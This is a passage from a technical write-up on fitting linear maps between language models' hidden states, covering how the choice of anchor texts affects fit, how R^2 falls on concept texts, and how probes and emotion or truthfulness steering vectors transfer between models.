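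Adding 64 task texts raised accuracy on DBpedia from 67% to 91%. Fitting the map uses no labels, so these texts only have to be run through both models. Ridge shrinkage may explain how so few texts can matter. Suppose that 10,000 unrelated texts have a variance of 0.001 along a direction that separates the task's classes, and that 64 task texts have a variance of 10 along it. With a penalty of 0.1, adding the task texts raises the share of the coefficient that remains after shrinkage from 1% to 39%.

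These are final embeddings, designed to work well with simple classifiers, so the figures may not hold for the middle layers of chat models. The finding about anchors probably does hold there, since Kotama and colleagues' stitch also improved on Wikipedia text after it was refit on that text.

### The fall in fit on concept texts

Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on Wikipedia sentences and measured $R^2$ on three kinds of text that the fit had not included.

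| Map | Wikipedia sentences | Reviews (sentiment) | Quiz answers (truthfulness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA to Qwen | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| LLaMA to Gemma | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Qwen to LLaMA | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Qwen to Gemma | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Gemma to LLaMA | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Gemma to Qwen | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.13 |

The fall in $R^2$ from 0.48–0.70 to 0.13–0.47 may overstate how badly the maps generalise, because quiz answers in one fixed format probably vary less than Wikipedia sentences. If the error stays at 0.4 while the variance falls from 1 to 0.5, $R^2$ drops from 0.6 to 0.2 even though the map is just as accurate.

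The map may also be off by the same vector for every quiz answer, perhaps because of the answers' format. This error would lower $R^2$ but, like the map's offset, would not change how a probe ranks the answers or the difference between their means. The transferred probes did keep most of their performance.

$R^2$ also does not predict how well steering vectors transfer. For truthfulness, the two maps into Gemma have the highest $R^2$ on quiz answers, yet their vectors kept the smallest shares of the native effect, 0.44 and 0.53. The map from Gemma to Qwen has the lowest $R^2$, and its vector kept the largest share, 0.69. Six pairs from three models are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a high $R^2$ on the right kind of text does not guarantee good transfer.

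### Generic photographs and neutral faces

*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* compares two sets of 3,000 anchor photographs for transferring six emotion vectors from Ministral-3 to Qwen3-VL. One set comes from ImageNet and shows many kinds of objects, and the other shows neutral faces.

| | ImageNet | Neutral faces | Qwen3-VL's own vectors |
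|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine with Qwen3-VL's own emotion vectors | 0.47 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Rise in log-probability of the intended emotion | 3.33 | 4.11 | 4.96 |

Without a map, the vectors had essentially no selective effect. Fitting the map on 3,000 generic photographs recovered two thirds of the native steering effect, and fitting it on 3,000 neutral faces recovered 83%. Since the sets are the same size, the difference must come from what the images show. Neutral faces still vary in age, lighting, pose and mouth shape, and the directions that encode a smile probably overlap with some of these. They also differ slightly in expression, so the set may contain a little of the concept being steered.

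These maps are rotations, which may be one reason the generic anchors did so well. Unlike a rotation, a ridge map fitted on the same photographs would shrink any emotion direction that hardly varies in them. The study didn't fit a ridge map for comparison. The ImageNet vectors also kept 67% of the steering effect, more than the 47% their cosine would predict if only the part of the mapped vector along the native one had any effect. Either the remaining part also promotes the emotion, or the push, at half the average length of a state, was so strong that weakening it reduced the effect less than proportionally.

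### When more anchors do not help

Adding more text of the same kind reduces the noise in a map, but it can't supply directions that such text lacks or make a nonlinear relation linear. Suppose again that model A's state is $(s, t)$ and model B's is $(s, t + s^2)$. On texts where $s$ is close to 0, the best affine map ignores $s$ when it predicts B's second number. On texts where $s$ is close to 3, the best affine map adds about 6 for every unit of $s$. However many anchors are used, each map is accurate on the texts it was fitted to and badly wrong on the other set.

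Refitting the map on texts that express the concept can separate these causes. If a map fitted on thousands of reviews accurately predicts hidden states on other reviews, then either the Wikipedia anchors lacked the right variation or the relation has a different slope on reviews, and better anchors solve the problem either way. If the map predicts those states badly, the two models' states on reviews are not linearly related at those layers, or the models encode different things about the reviews.

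Finally, a map may fail for reasons that no choice of anchors can fix. Bello and colleagues hypothesize a linear relation only for inputs of the kind that both models' training data cover. If one model learned Hungarian and the other didn't, running Hungarian text through both will produce plenty of pairs, but the second model will have no Hungarian features to map. When one model generates text through another's output head, anchors also can't correct for mismatched tokenizers or a weak source model.
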